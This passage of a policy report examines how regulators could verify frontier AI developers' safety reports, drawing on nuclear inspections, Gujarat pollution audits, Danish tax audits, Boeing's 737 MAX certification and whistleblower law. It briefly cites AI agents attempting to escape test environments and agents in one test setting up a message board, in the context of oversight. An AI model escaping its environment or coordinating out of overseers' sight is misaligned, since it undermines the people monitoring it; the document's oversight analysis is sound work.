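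### Counting runs instead of incidents

Inspectors can't check AI incident counts against anything like a material balance. Plutonium that enters a plant must leave it, stay there or decay at a known rate, but no physical law fixes how many times a model will try to escape its test environment. A developer that reports 12 incidents in one quarter and none in the next may have fixed the problem, changed its tests or stopped looking, and inspectors can't tell which from the numbers alone.

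Test runs are easier to account for than nuclear material. Every run that starts must finish, crash, be stopped or still be running. Suppose the invented developer, which reported 10,000 runs when its computing records showed 10,400, can show that 250 of the extra runs were restarts after crashes. That leaves 150 unexplained. Because runs come in whole numbers, measurement error can't explain the gap, though people may disagree about what counts as a run. The checker can ask for a list of the 150 runs, who started them and what the transcripts show. An honest developer that kept its logs should be able to answer in hours rather than months.

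Auditors can also count computing power, but the small share of a company's total use that an audit can't account for could still hide a large training run.

The closest AI equivalent of dust in a glove box is a record that an activity leaves behind but nobody intended as evidence, such as network traffic, a cloud provider's bill or a log on a website that an agent visited. Dates can also reveal discrepancies. If a developer says a test took place in March but the transcript refers to software released in May, someone should ask why.

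AI developers have advantages that North Korea lacked. They usually understand their own technology better than the people checking it, so a checker is less likely to surprise them. They can also delete a log much faster than anyone can empty a reactor. When following up, checkers should therefore ask the company to preserve the relevant records before explaining exactly what looks wrong.

The figure for honest explanations may also be too optimistic for AI, because developers change their systems quickly, keep records for engineering rather than inspection, and sometimes don't know what their own agents have done. The return visits to OpenAI, for instance, filled a large gap in the transcripts and did not reveal a lie.

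### What false alarms cost

In the invented example, 380 of the 440 reports with discrepancies are honest. If the regulator sent three specialists for six days to investigate each of the 440, the same effort as at OpenAI, it would take 7,920 working days, or about 36 people working full time for a year. Nearly nine-tenths of that time would go to investigating honest developers.

The regulator could instead begin each case with a written question that takes half a day to write and assess. The 440 questions would take 220 days, and full investigations of the 61 cases that remained unexplained would take 1,098. The total of 1,318 days is about a sixth of the time needed to investigate all 440 cases fully. Only 19 honest developers would face a full investigation. However, 18 false reporters with good explanations would avoid one, so the regulator should also investigate a few of the explained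 cases at random.

False alarms can also damage cooperation. Inspectors told PNNL that countries had avoided special inspections because a request implied suspicion, and Fischer concluded that the procedure had proved very confrontational. A developer that expects an accusation after every arithmetic error might publish fewer numbers, giving checkers less to compare. Routine questions sent to every developer whose figures don't match would carry less stigma.

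The IAEA escalated gradually, from questions and samples to visits, meetings with ministers and finally a formal demand. This gave North Korea many chances to clear up a mistake, but about seven months passed between the first inconsistencies and the demand. If Blix's dates are right, North Korea used some of that time to bury one of the sites. A regulator can avoid part of this problem by setting a deadline for each answer and deciding in advance what it will ask for if the answer is inadequate.

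## Two field experiments on whether checking makes reports more honest

The IAEA could question North Korea's declaration only after North Korea had submitted it. Checking would do more good if companies wrote accurate reports from the start because they expected someone to look. Economists have tested whether stricter checks have this effect on pollution auditors in India and taxpayers in Denmark. In each experiment they chose at random who would face the stricter check, so later differences in honesty were probably due to the check.

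### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to hire an outside auditor to measure their air and water pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Each plant originally chose and paid its own auditor, as developers in Illinois will. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year test of an alternative.

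The trial covered 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes. The 240 plants in the control group kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent staff to repeat some of the auditor's measurements, choosing which ones at random. These repeat visits were the back-checks.
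- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for readings that agreed with the back-checks.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in smoke, while the back-checks found that 59 percent did.

Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more honest under the new one, so the reform didn't work simply by replacing dishonest people.

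The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This result matters more than the gain in honesty, because a regulator wants accurate reports mainly so that companies will fix the problems reported. But the average drop in pollution was much smaller than the improvement in honesty. Many plants still broke the limit, although their auditors now reported the violations.

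Because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Auditors might report honestly without back-checks if the plant couldn't dismiss them, or back-checks might be enough even if the plant still paid the auditors. The bonus for accuracy came a year later, but by then auditors had also had a year to learn that the back-checks were real, so comparing the two years doesn't cleanly isolate the bonus's effect either. A government that copied only the cheapest part wouldn't know whether that part had made the reports more honest.

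Gujarat's regulator took the results seriously. 3ie reports that it began changing its rules to make audits independent.

### Choosing and paying an AI auditor

Illinois could copy most of the Gujarat system by assigning auditors, collecting their fees and adding back-checks.

Back-checks, like any random sample, can easily miss a single bad finding. If a second team rechecked one in five of an auditor's findings, it would probably expose an auditor who was habitually lenient, which was the problem in Gujarat. But if the auditor gave in to the developer only once, on the finding the developer cares about most, the second team would have only a 20 percent chance of catching it.

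Disagreements between AI auditors would be harder to interpret than disagreements between pollution auditors. A pollution reading is a number with a legal limit, but an auditor in Illinois must also judge whether a developer's senior safety staff have real authority, and two honest auditors could reach different conclusions. Back-checks would work best on the parts of an audit with a definite answer, such as the number of test runs, the score on a repeated evaluation, or whether a transcript shows an escape attempt. If the developer keeps its logs and the exact version of its model, a second team can examine the same evidence as the first. A second pollution inspector can't, because the smoke has blown away.

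Random assignment also requires a reasonable number of auditors. If only two firms were qualified, a developer would know it would get one of them and could try to stay on good terms with both, perhaps by offering them other work or jobs for their staff. Central payment wouldn't remove every kind of dependence. METR, for instance, would still need access to developers' models for its research, and a developer could threaten to withdraw that access no matter who paid for the audit.

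Even if Illinois gets honest audits, it could see less improvement than Gujarat did. The worst polluters in Gujarat had reason to fear the regulator once it knew about them. In Illinois, a critical audit report is not itself a violation, so a developer that receives one might suffer little beyond embarrassment.

### Paying auditors for finding problems

Bova et al. (2024) argue in *Both eyes open* that paying auditors for each problem they catch could destroy the market for good audits. They used evolutionary game theory, which models how people gradually copy strategies that work well for others.

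Auditors in their model are either careful or careless. A careful auditor catches 60 percent of unsafe companies but loses 1 unit of money on each audit, because it has to invest in skilled staff and new tools. A careless auditor catches none and breaks even. The government cannot tell which kind an auditor is, but companies can see this before they decide whether to cut corners on safety.

Suppose the government pays a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company an auditor catches. Companies facing a careful auditor behave safely, so the careful auditor earns no bounties and loses 1 unit, while the careless auditor breaks even. Auditors learn to stop investing, companies learn they can operate unsafely again, and in the long run no auditor is careful.

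Now suppose the government pays every auditor 1.2 units, but takes the money back from any auditor that misses an unsafe company. The careful auditor deters its client from cutting corners, keeps the payment and ends up with 0.2. The careless auditor's client cuts corners, so that auditor loses the payment and ends up with zero, which makes being careful the better choice. Bova et al. call such payments "vigilant incentives". The Gujarat reform was similar, since auditors received a fixed fee whether or not they found a violation, and back-checks could expose violations they had missed.

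These figures assume that the government always learns what a careless auditor missed, which is optimistic for AI. If it discovered only a fraction m of the failures, a careless auditor would keep the payment the rest of the time, and careful work would be more profitable only if the payment exceeded 1/m units. A payment of 1.2 units would be enough only if the government discovered more than 83 percent of failures. If it discovered 20 percent, it would have to pay more than 5 units per audit. Back-checks and better detection of incidents would make the scheme cheaper.

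The scheme also depends on companies responding to good auditing. If they cut corners regardless, even a careful auditor will fail to catch some of them and lose the payment. In the model, a careful auditor would then keep the payment only 36 percent of the time and lose about 0.57 units on average, so carelessness would again be more profitable. The government could overcome this by paying more than about 2.8 units, but Bova et al. found that large payments also encourage strict auditing of low-risk technologies, which slows companies down for little benefit.

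The main model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. When Bova et al. concentrated the market around 10 companies, paying auditors helped less, which is discouraging because Illinois's audit rule will cover only a few developers. The model also concerns unsafe behaviour more than false reports. It is most useful as a warning about bounties, which look efficient but pay nothing to an auditor whose presence has kept a company honest.

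### Danish tax returns

Duflo and colleagues mainly studied the honesty of auditors, while Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied the people filing the reports. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers and deliberately did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people from both halves.

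Denmark's tax authority learns about most income from third parties, such as employers who report wages and banks that report interest. These reports covered about 95 percent of the income in the study, and people evaded tax on only about 0.3 percent of that income. The evasion rate was around 40 percent on income that taxpayers reported themselves, such as earnings from self-employment. The overall rate was only about 2 percent because so little income was self-reported.

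Some of this "evasion" must have been honest error, since auditors often can't tell why income is missing. The audits will also have missed some income, particularly cash payments that left no record, so the true rate for self-reported income may have been higher.

People who had been audited reported more income the next year than people who had not. So did people who had received a threatening letter. Both effects appeared only in self-reported income, not in income the authority already knew about from an employer or a bank.

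Past audits could have raised reported income in more than one way. An audit may convince people that another is likely, but it also teaches them what they got wrong, so an honest person who had misunderstood the rules would report more income afterwards too. The letters have a similar problem, because any letter from the tax authority may remind people to be careful. However, one version of the letter told recipients that they would certainly be audited, and the other gave them a 50 percent chance. Everyone in both groups got a letter, so the difference between the groups comes from the stated chance of an audit. The letter that said an audit was certain had the larger effect, which is good evidence that people were responding to the risk of detection.

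The comparison between the two kinds of income is less reliable, because nobody assigned third-party reporting at random. Waiters and builders can hide income more easily than civil servants, and may differ from them in other ways. Still, the size of the gap is hard to explain without third-party reporting. Kleven and colleagues concluded that Danes evade little tax mainly because they can't, rather than because they don't want to.

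A frontier developer's safety report is like a tax return on which almost all the income is self-reported. The developer counts the test runs, reads the transcripts and decides what to call an incident. The closest equivalents of the employers and banks that report income to tax authorities are cloud providers that bill for computing power, outside firms that build tests, and websites that agents visit. If a regulator received some of their records directly, the developer would know that certain false statements would almost certainly be caught.

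But the other party has to be reasonably independent. A contractor that builds a developer's tests wants to keep the contract, and a developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to report on it. Many important facts, such as what staff knew about a risk, have no outside record. The Danish results suggest that a credible threat of an audit would help with those.

Threatening letters cost little to send, but Denmark's worked because recipients believed the tax authority could examine their affairs thoroughly. The EU's AI Office could make a similar threat convincingly, but California's Office of Emergency Services has no stated power to demand records, so its threat would not be convincing.

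### When a false report pays

A simple calculation shows how likely detection has to be before honesty becomes the profitable choice. Suppose a developer would gain G from a false report. If nobody finds out, it keeps G. If somebody does, it loses G and pays a fine F. With a chance p of detection, the false report is worth (1 − p) × G − p × F on average, and an honest report is worth zero. Honesty pays when

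p > G / (G + F).

Illinois can impose its maximum fines for false statements, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover, which would be $1.95 billion for a developer with $65 billion in annual revenue. That developer would take in about $178 million a day, or more than $1.8 million every 15 minutes.

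| Gain from the false report | Illinois, first violation ($1 million) | Illinois, later violation ($3 million) | EU maximum ($1.95 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.8 million | 64% | 38% | 0.1% |
| $178 million | 99.4% | 98.3% | 8% |

Each percentage is the chance of detection above which a developer can expect to make more money by being honest than by lying. For a lie worth one day's revenue, Illinois would have to be almost certain to catch the developer.

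The real chances of being caught may be much lower. In the earlier example of one falsified evaluation among 50, the auditor had a 20 percent chance of picking it. At that rate the fine has to be more than four times the gain, or over $7.2 million for the smaller lie and over $712 million for the larger. Illinois's fines are too small in both cases, while the EU's maximum would be enough for either.

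A day's revenue is a rough estimate of what a developer could gain by lying in a report. It may be too high, because revenue is not profit and a developer that releases a model a day late may collect the same money later. But the gain could also be larger, because an honest report of a serious problem could delay a release by months, during which customers might move to a competitor. A developer trying to raise money might have even more to gain.

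The formula also overstates the law's deterrent effect, because it assumes that a developer loses the gain if caught. A developer that released a model early and was caught a year later would probably have kept a year's revenue, and the Illinois fines don't take that back. Without forfeiture, honesty is more profitable only if p × F is greater than G, so a $3 million fine could never deter a lie worth more than $3 million, even if detection were certain.

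The attorney general might be able to count several violations in one false report, but it would take 60, each fined at the maximum, to reach $178 million and lower the required chance of detection to 50 percent. A court might not accept that a single misleading number was 60 violations. The developer could also avoid the fine under the law's good-faith exception, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions.

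Companies don't make decisions purely with formulas like this. Some people won't lie even when they would gain from it, and one engineer with a conscience can expose a false report. The formula is still useful for judging whether a law gives a dishonest company a reason to report honestly. On these figures, Illinois's fines alone don't provide that reason.

### Investors, customers and reputation

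A developer caught lying would probably lose far more in other ways. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the Illinois law creates no private right of action, so investors and customers cannot sue under it. But investors can sue under federal securities law if a company misled them about something important to its share value.

Those claims could reach billions of dollars. Suppose a developer sells $50 billion of shares to the public after understating the risk that a regulator will block the release of its next model. If the truth comes out and the shares fall by 5 percent, buyers lose $2.5 billion. If the company expected to pay all of that, a lie worth $178 million would be unprofitable if the chance of detection were above about 7 percent.

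In practice, a developer sued over a false statement would expect to pay much less than investors lost, because companies usually settle such cases for a fraction of the losses and insurance often covers part of the settlement. Investors would have to show that the false statement mattered to the share price, which is easier for a hidden regulatory problem than for a wrong count of test runs. In many fraud cases they must also prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. The rules are stricter for the official document in which a company offers its shares to the public, where it can be liable for an important false statement even if nobody intended to deceive. A developer that is about to go public therefore has a strong reason to get that document right, but this reason applies only partly to its system cards.

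Securities law could also make safety reports less informative. A company's lawyers can reduce the risk of making a false statement by checking a claim or deleting it, and deleting is quicker. A precise claim such as "no incidents in 10,000 runs" might become a vague assurance that the company takes incidents seriously, which leaves investors little to sue over and auditors little to verify.

Customers could cancel contracts, and a government department or a hospital might be especially reluctant to keep buying from a company that had lied about safety. How much money the developer would lose depends on what alternatives its customers have. A customer that has built its software around one developer's model may complain but keep buying.

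Reputation is harder to weigh because it affects honest companies too. A developer that admits an incident gets bad publicity, and avoiding that publicity is part of what it gains by lying. In the formula, a public that reacts strongly to incidents increases both F and G. Reputation encourages honesty only if people punish a company much more for hiding an incident than for having one. If journalists and customers treat every disclosure as a scandal, companies have more reason to hide incidents.

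### Penalties that discourage reports

Tougher penalties can have the same unwelcome effect. Greenberg Traurig lists failing to report a critical incident as a violation in Illinois, so the state can fine a developer for it. But most of the incidents from the summer of 2026 probably fell below the legal threshold for mandatory reporting. Regulators will learn about such incidents mainly if developers report them voluntarily, and a developer may worry that a report will expose it to a fine or lawsuit over something else.

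If an incident carries a $1 million fine and the developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the regulator will find out by itself, reporting the incident costs the developer $1 million, while keeping quiet costs $100,000 on average. To make reporting cheaper, the regulator would have to add a penalty of more than $9 million for concealment. If it tripled the fine for the incident, it would also have to triple the concealment penalty, to more than $27 million.

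A safe harbour instead makes reporting cheaper. If the regulator waived 90 percent of the $1 million fine when a developer reported promptly, reporting would cost $100,000, the same as staying silent costs on average. Even a small extra penalty for concealment would then make reporting cheaper than silence.

Aviation has used safe harbours for decades. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics in the United States can report mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names before it shares what it has learned. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) discovers a violation by other means, it can still put the violation on record, but it will normally not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the person reported the violation within 10 days. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or people with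 a recent record of violations.

The FAA has a separate programme for companies, which is a closer model for AI developers. An airline that discovers it has accidentally broken a rule can avoid a fine if it tells the FAA before the FAA finds out, stops the violation immediately and agrees on a plan to prevent another.

The anonymity of the aviation system would be difficult to copy for AI. Removing a name usually protects the person who reported, because there are hundreds of thousands of American pilots. With only a few frontier developers, a description of an incident could easily identify the company, especially to competitors who know its products. A safe harbour for AI would have to rely more on legal protection and confidentiality.

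Kolt and colleagues proposed protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, they also suggested a sort of bond, which a developer would pay in advance and get back gradually as long as it participated in good faith. If the developer lost the bond for filing a false report, the bond would work like a larger fine. A bond of $178 million would lower the chance of detection needed to deter a lie worth one day's revenue from over 99 percent to about 50 percent. It would be difficult to persuade a company to pay that much to join a voluntary scheme.

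GovAI recommends only that governments pilot safe harbours, which seems about right. A badly designed safe harbour could let a developer escape responsibility for serious negligence by filing a quick report. The FAA's conditions would prevent much of this. An AI version should also require the developer to preserve its records, and it should not protect false statements in the report. Victims should remain free to sue, since OpenAI's candour is no good reason for Hugging Face to lose its right to compensation.

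Separating reports meant for learning from those meant for enforcement would also help, since few of the systems Wei and Heim examined serve both purposes. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, similarly argues that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response are different tools, and that confusing them produces mechanisms that do none of them well. The distinction is sound, although the Forum's members have an obvious interest in keeping some information from regulators. A developer could send near misses to a protected body like the one NASA runs, and still have to report serious incidents to a regulator that can impose fines.

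Checking is still necessary when there is a safe harbour. Suppose the regulator waives the whole fine for a developer that reports an incident, but the bad publicity would cost the developer $5 million however the news came out. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, staying silent is still cheaper unless the extra penalty for concealment exceeds $44 million. If better checking raised the chance of discovery to 50 percent, an extra penalty of just over $4 million would be enough. Pilots have a similar reason to use NASA's system, because radar and flight recorders may reveal their mistakes anyway.

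A safe harbour also doesn't help with incidents that a developer hasn't discovered. Harsh penalties for hiding known incidents could even discourage a company from looking, since it can't be punished for hiding incidents it doesn't know about. Anthropic found its three breaches within a day of starting to search, and a company more worried about liability might have put off the search. A safe harbour could therefore require developers to search their records regularly to qualify for protection.

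### Trying the experiment on AI developers

Frontier developers differ greatly from pollution auditors and Danish taxpayers. They have much larger gains at stake, and they employ the few people who fully understand the evidence. A regulator that wanted more direct evidence would have trouble copying either experiment. If it chose three of six developers at random for stricter checks, there would be 20 possible choices. Even if the three it chose were then the most honest, that would happen by chance one time in 20 if the checks had no effect.

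The regulator would learn more by assigning checks to claims within each report. Before developers wrote their reports, it could tell them which half of their main claims an auditor would definitely verify. After publication, the auditor would secretly verify a sample of the other half too. Fewer misstatements in the half that developers expected to be checked would be some evidence of deterrence. But developers might have achieved this by moving their most careful staff to that half, so the regulator would also have to see whether the unannounced half had become less accurate than in earlier years.

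## Boeing's certification staff and the incentives of employees who report

A frontier developer's employees write its safety reports. An employee may know that a report is wrong but depend on the company for a salary, shares and a career. Aviation has decades of experience with this problem, because the FAA lets a manufacturer's employees certify parts of its aircraft.

### How Boeing's employees act for the FAA

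A manufacturer has to show that a new aircraft meets the safety rules, and the FAA has to decide whether it does. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to make every decision itself, so it has delegated some of these decisions for more than 50 years. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains how this delegation worked at Boeing. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report after an 18-month investigation.

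Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a programme that authorised whole companies instead, which was fully in place by 2009. Boeing could now choose and manage its own "authorized representatives", and it had about 1,500 of them. They had to act for the FAA when they did certification work, but Boeing still paid and supervised them.

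The FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or one engineer for every 60 or so representatives. The FAA meant to delegate routine designs and keep new or safety-critical ones for itself. But on the 737 MAX, it had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft.

Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, faulty sensor data triggered MCAS, a program that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots could not overcome it.

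### What the representatives knew

The House Committee found four cases in which Boeing's representatives knew something important about the MAX and did not tell the FAA.

In 2013, Boeing staff worried that the FAA would demand more certification work and pilot training if they presented MCAS as a new function. They decided to keep using the name "MCAS" inside the company but describe the function to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. A representative approved this. When a Boeing lawyer described the decision to the committee in 2020, he said that staff had kept the name, but he left out what they had agreed to tell outsiders.

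Early in the programme, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and he judged the result "catastrophic". This cast doubt on Boeing's assumptions about how fast airline pilots would react. Several representatives knew about the test between 2015 and 2018, but none told the FAA.

In 2016, another representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, because a test pilot had struggled with this in flight. Boeing made minor adjustments and decided that the aircraft broke no requirement. The FAA never heard about the concern. The fourth case involved a cockpit alert that did not work on most MAX aircraft. The alert was not critical to safety, but the aircraft's certification required it. A representative knew of the fault in 2017 but did not report it.

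Some representatives raised safety concerns with colleagues, including one who asked what faulty sensor data would do to MCAS, a scenario close to what happened in the crashes. Their colleagues explained the concerns away, and no rule required the representatives to report the concerns to the FAA.

Boeing's procedures also discouraged direct contact between its representatives and the FAA's engineers by using managers and advisers as intermediaries, partly to spare the engineers from too many questions. An international review that the FAA commissioned found that representatives could contact the agency's engineers only about technical points, which kept the representatives from discussing their concerns freely.

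The crashes might still have happened if the representatives had been more candid. For example, FAA test pilots knew that Boeing had redesigned MCAS in 2016 but didn't tell the other FAA offices that needed to know. The committee also had the benefit of hindsight. In 2016, a slow reaction in a simulator was one of many test results, and a representative could honestly have believed that Boeing had dealt with it.

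### What the surveys found about pressure

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its representatives about "undue pressure". The House Committee wrote in its summary of findings that 39 percent had experienced such pressure. In the body of the same report, however, it wrote that 39 percent of respondents "perceived potential" undue pressure, which is a weaker claim because a person can perceive potential pressure that no one has applied. The survey also found that 29 percent were concerned about the consequences of reporting undue pressure.

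Even the weaker claim is worrying, since these people were making decisions for a safety regulator. The committee obtained the survey from a whistleblower. The two former managers who had run the MAX programme told the committee that they knew of the survey but did not regard undue pressure as a significant problem. The FAA also sent Boeing letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible pressure on representatives, according to Claims Journal (2020).

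The FAA had less influence over the representatives than their managers did. It could remove a representative who did the job badly, but rarely removed anyone, and one case under the older system took more than three years. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that engineers had once known they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. He thought this check had disappeared.

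### The 2020 law and the 2024 panel

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information about a new airliner, including details of systems that can operate the controls without a pilot's command. This largely removes the excuse that no rule required disclosure. The FAA must also approve the representatives a manufacturer chooses, and a supervisor who interferes with their certification work can face a civil penalty.

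The law also set up a panel of experts to examine how well the reforms were working. The FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024, draws on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents.

Boeing had separated the management of its representatives from its aircraft design teams and appointed an ombudsperson to advise the representatives. The panel concluded that the separation gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate, but that they could still do so through salaries and the rankings used to decide furloughs. Some representatives said their managers had begun to treat them differently or had changed their assignments without being asked.

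Some of the changes were mostly not followed in practice. Some representatives rarely dealt with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The company supervisor who influenced a representative's pay and promotion also took part in the annual audit of that representative's certification work. The panel asked Boeing for measurements showing whether its reforms had worked, but Boeing supplied none.

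In its statement on the findings, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations. One was that the FAA stop pressing representatives for information about matters outside their certification duties. The panel had heard that FAA staff sometimes asked them about such matters, including Boeing's oversight of its suppliers.

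That is hard to reconcile with the House Committee's complaint that representatives told the FAA too little. The panel's concern was reasonable, because people soon tell less to a colleague they suspect of informing on them. But a narrow definition of a representative's duties also helped keep the simulator test from the FAA. A clear duty to report any serious safety concern, whatever its subject, would make both problems less likely.

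### What an employee stands to gain and lose

A company and its employees can have very different interests in a false report. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer has $2 million in shares that the company will take back if the engineer leaves soon, and a false safety report would raise the share price by 1 percent. The engineer would gain $20,000 by staying silent, but could lose the $2 million if dismissed for speaking up. Even a 5 percent chance of dismissal would cost the engineer $100,000 on average, five times the gain from staying silent.

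For most staff, shares discourage honesty mainly because the company can take them away. But an executive with $2 billion in shares would gain $20 million from the same false report. The people who saw what the model did are often junior, and they usually have less to gain from a lie than senior staff do.

Managers can punish an employee without firing them, for instance by withholding a promotion or assigning dull work. This may be hard to prove, since a manager can nearly always give another reason. Staff can also judge from bonuses how much their employer values safety. The panel calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4 percent of Boeing executives' annual bonus for 2022.

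Loyalty can keep employees quiet even when no one threatens them. An engineer who likes and respects a colleague may accept that colleague's assurance that a problem is minor. Professional conscience can also push the same engineer to speak up. In February 2016, a Boeing representative wrote in an email about a "crisis in confidence". One worry was whether representatives were right to agree to configuration changes after the FAA had authorised an aircraft's official inspections and flight tests.

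Personal liability gives employees only a weak reason to be careful if prosecutors seldom succeed. Prosecutors charged a former Boeing pilot with deceiving the FAA about MCAS, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. In 2020, Boeing's board gave itself the power to take back bonuses from executives whose misconduct or negligent supervision compromised safety. That power covers the people with the most to gain from hiding a problem, but the board decides whether to use it.

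An employee can also leave and speak publicly. AI researchers are in demand, so many could find another job more easily than an aircraft engineer in Seattle. But a developer can make leaving more expensive. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it. Someone who leaves also stops seeing new evidence, so their knowledge soon goes out of date at a company that releases several models a year.

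Honesty can serve a company's interests in the long run. The crashes and the grounding that followed cost Boeing billions of dollars, far more than it could have saved by avoiding extra pilot training. But the damage from a false report may come years later, after the managers who benefited from it have been promoted or left.

### How many people must stay silent

A false report goes undetected only if everyone who knows it is false keeps quiet. Suppose an auditor interviews each of them separately and each has a 10 percent chance of revealing the truth. The chance that at least one reveals it is 27 percent if three people know and 88 percent if 20 do. In general, the chance is 1 − (1 − q)^k, where q is each person's chance of revealing the truth and k is the number of people who know.

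The formula assumes that people decide independently whether to report a problem. Boeing's employees did not, because they worked under the same procedures and heard the same reassurances. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a company has convinced everyone involved that a problem isn't worth reporting. Then the chance that an auditor learns of it by interviewing 20 people falls to 44 percent, and more interviews could not raise it above 50 percent.

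Boeing's representatives failed to volunteer information, rather than lying to an auditor who asked for it, so their record doesn't directly test interviews. The 2024 panel's interviews are better evidence. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, but staff told the panel about the changed assignments and the supervisors who had changed only on paper. Boeing's documents alone would probably not have revealed this. The interviews were better at exposing a general problem with the company than a particular defect in an aircraft, but the panel wasn't investigating particular defects.

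The questions an auditor asks matter as much as the number of people asked. If the invented AI developer omitted another team's 2,000 test runs from its report, members of that team would know that the model had escaped twice, but they might not know that the report left this out. They could then honestly tell an auditor that they knew of no false statements. The auditor should ask what they saw the model do, which concerns they raised, and who decided that each concern was resolved. Those questions would also have suited the Boeing representatives, who had often raised the right concern and then accepted a bad answer.

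The auditor should also choose the interviewees. METR held a single interview for its first review of Anthropic, after an open call for volunteers, and a volunteer may be unusually critical or unusually loyal. Interviewing many people also protects them, because it's harder for managers to identify who revealed a problem among 30 employees than among two.

### Whistleblower protection

Employees who don't want to wait for an auditor can go to the authorities, and the protection they have depends on where they work.

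California's SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. A developer may not use a contract to stop them. Many other engineers and most contractors lack this protection, although California's general employment law covers employees who report illegal conduct.

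Similar protections take effect in Illinois in January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports that large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process, update the employee who made a report every month and send directors a summary every quarter. California's SB 53 has nearly the same requirement, although the firm presents the Illinois one as an advance. Employees in Illinois can also use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline.

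New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. An employee in New York would have to rely on the state's general labour law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal or a substantial and specific danger to the public.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects more kinds of people, covering contractors, shareholders and former employees as well as current staff. Since August 2026 it has applied to violations of the AI Act. People can report to the authorities without first telling the company, and in limited circumstances they can go public. If the employer then treats them badly, it has to prove that it had another reason. But most research staff at the largest developers work in the United States, and it is unclear how much European law would help them.

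These laws mainly protect reports of illegality or serious danger, so they would be hard to use in a case like Boeing's, where the company had decided that the repeated activation of MCAS broke no requirement. Similarly, an AI engineer might know that a monitor skipped crashed runs without knowing whether this made the company's report unlawful. A law that also protected reports of material errors in safety documents would help, because the engineer would not have to prove a catastrophe or a crime.

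Protection against retaliation also comes late. An employee who wins a lawsuit after three years may still have lost the career the law was meant to protect.

### Internal reporting channels

In September 2026, OpenAI set up an internal channel for reporting incidents involving its models. Such a channel can help catch honest mistakes quickly, since an engineer may mention a strange result to a colleague long before contacting a government. But OpenAI can dismiss the employees who report, and it reads their reports first.

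Boeing launched a confidential reporting website called Speak Up in 2019, but the 2024 panel found that employees doubted its anonymity and preferred to tell their managers. Boeing didn't consistently record what employees told their managers, or tell people who filed reports what happened as a result. Managers could end up investigating complaints from their own teams.

A reporting channel also can't help much if the company receives a warning and makes a bad decision, as OpenAI did when it let the ExploitGym test continue after staff had found the agents' message board. An outside auditor could still use the channel's records. If staff reported 40 incidents and the company disclosed six, the auditor could ask how it handled the other 34. To make that comparison reliable, the company would have to number every report and prevent anyone from deleting one.

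### Internal audit

Banks and listed companies commonly have internal auditors, who check the company's controls and report to the board rather than to the managers they examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, consider how AI developers could do the same.

An in-house team would have the best access, because it could work inside the company's secure systems and follow a problem for years. Outsiders might complain that the company was checking its own work, and an auditor who came from a safety team might have to judge controls that he or she had designed. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period to prevent this. Hiring an outside firm for all the work would look more independent, but the company would have to share more secrets. Gomez and colleagues favour having a senior employee run the audits and bring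 in outside specialists.

They cite METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report as an example of such a mixture. That review also shows the arrangement's weakness, since METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust.

Gomez and colleagues also warn that an audit of a company's governance can overlook its technology. The credit-reporting company Equifax had policies for handling security problems before its 2017 data breach but had not fixed a vulnerability it knew about. Boeing's new reporting lines had a similar weakness, since some representatives still worked for their old supervisors. An internal auditor therefore has to look at test records and talk to engineers as well as read policies.

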